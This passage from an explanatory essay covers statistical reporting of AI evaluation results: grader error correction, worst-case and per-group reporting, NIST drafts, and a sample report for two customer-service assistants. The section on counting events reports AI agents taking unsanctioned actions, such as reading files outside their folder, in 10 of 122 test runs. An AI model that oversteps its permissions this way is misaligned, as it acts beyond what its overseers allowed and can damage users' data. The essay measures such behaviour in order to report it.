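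measured rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Suppose the true failure rate θ is 0.1%, the grader catches every failure, and the false-alarm rate f is 1%. In 100,000 answers, the grader correctly flags 100 failures and wrongly flags 999 other answers. Only about 9% of the 1,099 flags are real failures, and the measured rate is 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, point out that at this true rate, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would make about half of the flags false.

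Solving the equation for θ gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this correction to language models used as graders and estimates r and f from answers whose correct labels are known. In the example, the correction recovers the true rate of 0.1% only if the estimate of f is almost exactly right. An estimate of 0.9% instead of 1% gives a corrected rate of 0.2%, twice the true rate, and an estimate of 1.1% gives one slightly below zero. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 acceptable answers with reliable labels.

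Having people check every flag takes less work, since there are only 1,099. This removes the false alarms but does not find the failures that the grader missed. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language-model judge for agents that carry out transactions recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If such a judge reports failures in 10% of conversations, the true rate could be 29–56%, depending on its false-alarm rate. According to the paper, if the judge reports none, its result sets no limit on the true rate without independent checks by people.

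Assistant D's clean record is therefore only as reliable as its grader. The rule of three gave an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate for 1,000 conversations without a failure. If the grader catches one failure in five and never gives a false alarm, the limit rises to 1.5%. We can't calculate a limit without knowing what share of failures the grader catches.

Checking a random sample of unflagged answers may not help much. If the grader had caught only 20 of the 100 failures in the earlier example, the other 80 would be spread over about 99,000 unflagged answers, and checking 1,000 of them would turn up fewer than one failure on average.

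Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest use reweighting to find more violations among the posts that people see. An automatic risk score makes suspicious posts more likely to enter the sample, but every post keeps some chance of selection. Each selected post counts in inverse proportion to that chance. The risk score affects only which posts the grader examines, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. Pinterest has used the system daily for over a year, with a language model as the grader and regular human checks. An evaluator could select an assistant's conversations for human review in the same way.

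## What an evaluation report should contain

A failure rate estimate is useful only if the people who decide whether to use the system see it. Researchers who checked published results in one field found that three quarters gave no measure of variability.

### What researchers publish

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests of whether AI hiring tools treat groups of applicants fairly. It covers 28 sets of results from 22 studies, all taken from an earlier survey. Twenty-one of the sets give only point estimates, meaning single figures without an interval, standard deviation or distribution. Three give some measure of variability for part of their results, and four give one throughout.

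The 28 sets all concern hiring and were not a random sample. If they had been, the 95% interval for the share with only point estimates would run from 57% to 87%. The studies date from 2018 to 2022, so the count describes reporting practices in academic fairness research in those years and may not apply to companies that test today's models.

Wilson and colleagues also found that 20 of the 21 fairness metrics in these studies can't measure how likely unfair treatment is, because their values don't follow the rules of probability. This matters less than the missing intervals, because an evaluator can put an interval around almost any metric, or count how often the metric crosses a limit.

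Burnell and colleagues attribute the lack of detail in evaluation reports to incentives in AI research. Researchers gain prestige by beating the previous best score, conferences limit the length of papers and set short deadlines, and new methods get more attention than the experiments that test them. Publishing the result for every item also takes extra work and earns little credit, and many researchers fear that doing so will help others find flaws in their systems or publish a follow-up first.

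### A hiring test with more than an average

To show what fuller reporting adds, Wilson and colleagues reanalysed data from a 2024 study of résumé screening. In that study, language models ranked equally qualified invented applicants for real job advertisements, and the applicants differed only in names that suggested their race and gender. The new analysis looked at the top 50 applicants in each ranking and calculated

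disparate impact = lowest selection rate of any group / highest selection rate of any group

A value of 1 means equal treatment. Under a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a value below 0.8 is a sign of discrimination.

For one model, GritLM, the average ratio between Black and white men was 0.763, with a 95% interval of 0.759 to 0.768. About 45% of the rankings met the 0.8 rule, but the worst had a ratio of 0.042, which corresponds to 2 places for one group and 48 for the other if the groups are the same size. A reader who saw only the average and its interval might conclude that the model was slightly unfair in every ranking.

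The share of rankings counted as discriminatory was 55.4% with a limit of 0.8, but 20.7% with a limit of 0.666, which Wilson and colleagues derived from a test of statistical significance. Each share had an interval only two or three percentage points wide, so chance explains very little of the gap. Readers given only one of these shares could not have seen how much the result depended on the evaluator's definition of a failure.

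Wilson and colleagues then put the results on an "AI Risk Report Card". It lists the activity, the possible harm, and the harm's severity. It also describes the uncertainty that comes from chance and the uncertainty that comes from gaps in knowledge, such as the lack of agreement on what counts as discrimination. The card ends with an overall risk level.

The second kind is a useful addition because no confidence interval covers it. But the card describes the first as "Minimal Variability" because the average hardly changes from sample to sample, even though single rankings ranged from 0.04 to 1.0 and each applicant faces only one ranking. The card gives the extremes but not how common very unequal rankings are, so a low percentile would have described the risk to an applicant better. Wilson and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether the card is useful.

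### What the guidance asks for

NIST has drafted voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, on automated tests of language models. NIST released the first public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. International guidance from July 2026 still cites that draft.

Princeton University's comment on the draft goes through the practices one by one and asks for additions.

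| Subject | In the draft | Addition requested |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the average | Covers variation between items and between a model's answers | Show how much comes from each |
| Item-level results | Evaluators should consider publishing them | Publish the variation between runs of each task too |
| Worst results | An emerging practice when choosing the aims of high-stakes tests | Report the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were |
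| Wording and test conditions | Warns that the statistics may leave out their effects | Report how scores change when they vary |
| The system's own confidence | Absent | Compare it with actual results |
| Transcripts | Releasing them is an emerging practice | Treat them as a precondition for judging safety |
| Claims | Evaluators should qualify them | Say whether they apply to supervised or fully autonomous use |

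The draft therefore mentions worst results as a possible aim but, judging by the Princeton researchers' requests, does not recommend them as a standard part of the analysis. An evaluator could follow the draft closely and publish a mean, an interval and a carefully worded claim, none of which would reveal assistant C's 20 failures.

Not every addition makes sense for every test. A wrong answer to a multiple-choice chemistry question has no inherent severity, and a transcript of it adds little. The case for these additions is much stronger for agents, whose actions have consequences, and Princeton's evidence comes from agents. Its researchers found the wrong charges and refunds described earlier by checking transcripts, because a final accuracy score doesn't separate them from other errors.

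In AI 800-3, NIST also wants evaluators to state whether they are measuring accuracy on the benchmark's own questions or on similar ones, and to disclose the assumptions behind their intervals. Evaluators can do each in one sentence.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Its July guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), tells outside evaluators to define a test's purpose before developing or running it, and to state that purpose in the report. It also asks them to check automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample, and to record any change to prompts or scoring rules, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

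These are good protections against choosing a method by its results. But the document doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it excludes the tests most likely to reveal severe failures: agent tests, attacks on safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave. The International Network adds in a footnote that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility. This requirement is stronger than NIST's, but a reproducible average can still hide a severe failure.

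NIST is preparing more guidance. It took comments until 6 October on AI 200-2 (NIST, 2026), a broader framework for testing AI. It is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), a draft about uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves what people can do. Evaluators who want to report worst results now will have to design much of the report themselves.

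### A one-page report on assistants C and D

A company choosing between C and D could start its report with the facts that apply to both. The limit on lost records comes from the section on minimum scores.

| Field | Entry for both assistants |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether the assistant may handle customers' accounts without human review |
| Test population | 1,000 conversations, one run each; selection method unknown |
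| Limit, fixed before the test | Lost records in at most 1 of 10,000 conversations |
| Weights | None, because quality is the only metric |
| Use of the mean | Ranks only those assistants that meet the limit |

The results come next, with 95% intervals or limits in brackets.

| Field | Assistant C | Assistant D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean quality | 0.931 (0.923 to 0.939) | 0.920 (0.917 to 0.920) |
| 1st percentile | 0 (0 to 0) | 0.92 (0.92 to 0.92) |
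| Average of the worst 5% | 0.57 (0.37 to 0.72) | 0.92 (at least 0.86) |
| Severe failures | 20, or 2.0% (1.2% to 3.1%) | None (at most 0.3%) |
| Less severe failures | No data | No data |
| Worst event | Loss of a customer's records | None observed |
| Worst group and its size | No data | No data |
| Variation between runs | No data | No data |
| Grader's error rate | No data | No data |
| Item-level scores | 0.95 on 980 conversations, 0 on 20 | 0.92 on all 1,000 |
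| Result against the limit | Exceeds it | Not shown to meet it |
| Claims the test does not support | That customers will see a failure rate of 2% | That D never loses records |

D's scores never varied, so the standard formula gives an interval of zero width for its mean. The lower limit of 0.917 instead assumes that D fails completely in 0.3% of conversations, the upper bound that the rule of three gives after 1,000 conversations without a failure.

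The company can't approve either assistant for unsupervised work based on this evidence. C clearly breaks the limit. D may well meet it, but 1,000 conversations are too few to show that. For now, the company could use D with a person checking any change to an account. C would have looked like the better choice in a report that gave only the two means.

Since the 5th percentile would have favoured C, the company should choose the percentile along with the limit, before it has any scores.

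### The fields that stay empty

Five parts of the report have no data, and they differ in how much it would cost to fill them.

The worst group's score is the easiest worst-case result to report. The company only has to record each customer's language and type of request, which it probably knows already. It could then check whether C's 20 failures all came from one kind of request, such as merging two accounts. If so, it could block those requests and test C again on new conversations. It should report the size of each group next to its score.

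The report should also state how the conversations were selected, since this is easy to record at the time and impossible to reconstruct later. If the company drew them at random from its real traffic, C's failure rate of 2% is a fair forecast. If staff wrote them to be difficult, the real rate may be much lower, and readers can't tell from the report by how much.

Reporting less severe failures requires a definition of them and a grader to apply it. A score of 0.92 on every conversation might mean that assistant D is always slightly clumsy, or that the scale is too coarse to separate a clumsy reply from a misleading one. To estimate the grader's error rate, people need to check some of the conversations, including ones the grader passed. Only measuring the variation between runs requires running the assistants again.

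A report should include a field even when there is no data for it. Readers who see "no data" next to "variation between runs" know what to ask the vendor. If the field is left out, they may assume that the vendor checked.

### Counting events and counting runs

Real agents can misbehave several times in one run. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Both counts are useful because the number of actions doesn't show how many runs they occurred in.

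Of the 122 runs, 10 (8.2%) had at least one unsanctioned action, with an exact 95% interval of about 4% to 15%. The 19 unsanctioned actions average 0.16 per run, which is not the chance that a run includes one, because a run can have more than one. The 10 affected runs averaged 1.9 such actions each, so either an agent that misbehaved once was likely to do so again in the same run, or a few runs had many.

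The interval assumes that the 122 runs were independent. If several runs used the same task, a task on which agents tend to overstep could account for many of the 10 cases, and the interval would be too narrow. For example, if there were about ten runs per task, with a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same task, correcting for clustering would make the interval nearly twice as wide, equivalent to that from about 33 independent runs. A report should therefore give the number of different tasks as well as the number of runs.

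Neither count measures severity. Nineteen attempts to read a file outside the agent's folder would worry most people less than one deleted database. The report should describe the most serious action alongside the counts, in enough detail for readers to judge it.

### Do decision-makers need one number?

A manager who has to choose among 20 assistants can't study 20 full reports.

But the manager can make a decision without relying on a single score. The company above can apply its limit first and then rank the remaining assistants by mean score, so the ranking still uses one number. If the headline has room for a second number, the count of severe failures is the best choice, as in "average quality 0.931, severe failures in 20 of 1,000 conversations".

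The alternative is to combine everything into one overall grade, as the risk card for résumé screening does when it labels moderate harm with high uncertainty "Very High Risk". Such a label is easy to remember, but a reader can't tell whether better evidence or a better model would improve it. Combining the parts also reintroduces compensation, because whoever writes the rule decides how much good evidence can make up for serious harm.

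There is little evidence on how readers use longer reports. Wilson and colleagues note that how best to communicate risk is still an open question, and that people judge a risk partly by how familiar it is and how much control they think they have over it. A manager might ignore the second number or give too much weight to one vivid failure.

### More statistics, more room to choose

Each extra statistic also gives a developer another chance to find a flattering one. Of the seven summaries of C and D compared earlier, C does better on three, including the mean and the 5th percentile, and D does better on four. Either developer could report only the favorable figures, all of them accurate.

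This is a serious objection to letting evaluators add whatever statistics they like, but it doesn't apply in the same way to a fixed list. If everyone has to fill in the same fields, the developer of C must either report the 20 failures or leave the tail average conspicuously blank. For breakdowns by group, Burnell and colleagues similarly recommend naming the important features in advance and correcting for the number of comparisons.

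Publishing all the scores is the strongest protection, because readers can then calculate any summary the developer left out. Burnell and colleagues suggest that journals and funders require this, and that researchers get credit when others use their results. Stanford's HELM project has published item-level results for many models, so it can be done on a large scale.

Burnell and colleagues also want evaluators to release information about every test item, but the International Network advises keeping questions or answers private where possible, because models that have seen a test in training may score higher than they would on new questions. An evaluator can do both by publishing each item's category and score under an anonymous number and withholding the text. Readers can then recompute every percentile and group average. An independent reviewer should have access to the full test, because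 readers can't check without it whether the questions were fair or the grading correct.

### The cost of repeated runs

Princeton's researchers ran every task five times. At that rate, a test of 1,000 conversations takes 5,000 runs, and each run can be expensive if the agent works for hours. The International Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

An evaluator can learn something about variation by repeating only part of an evaluation. After C's first 1,000 conversations, the company could rerun the 20 that failed four times each, which adds 80 runs, or 8%. If C fails at random in 2% of all conversations, only one or two of the reruns should fail, whereas all 80 will fail if C always fails on those requests. A result in between would suggest that C is much more likely to fail on some requests than on others, but doesn't fail on them every time.

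The company can block requests that always fail, but if the failures are random, it needs a safeguard on every conversation, such as backing up the records before each change.

The reruns must not replace the original scores. If the company counted a conversation as passed whenever at least one of the five attempts succeeded, C's failure rate would fall towards zero even though C had not changed. Rerunning only the failures also misses requests that passed by luck the first time, so the evaluator should rerun a random sample of the passes too if the budget allows.

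This shortcut doesn't work for D, which had no failures to repeat. Extra runs for D are better used on new conversations, which can reveal failures on requests that the first 1,000 didn't include.

### A short version for small budgets

A small organisation may only be able to afford 60 conversations. It can still publish a sound report if it includes

- the purpose of the test and the limit on severe failures, both fixed in advance
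- the number of conversations and how the organisation chose them
- the mean with an interval suited to small samples
- the number of severe failures, the upper limit on their rate and a description of the worst one
- a file with every score
- a list of what the test did not measure.

A report on 60 conversations can leave out the average score of the worst 5%, because that is only three conversations and reading them in full is more informative. Group scores are also of little use unless one group fails badly.

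A test of 60 conversations is much more useful for rejecting a system than for approving one. If none of the 60 contains a severe failure, the true rate could still be as high as 5%, which is too high to trust an assistant with customers' records. But a single severe failure puts the lower bound at about 0.04%, four times the company's limit of 1 in 10,000. One person can also read all 60 conversations, which avoids most of the errors of an automatic grader.
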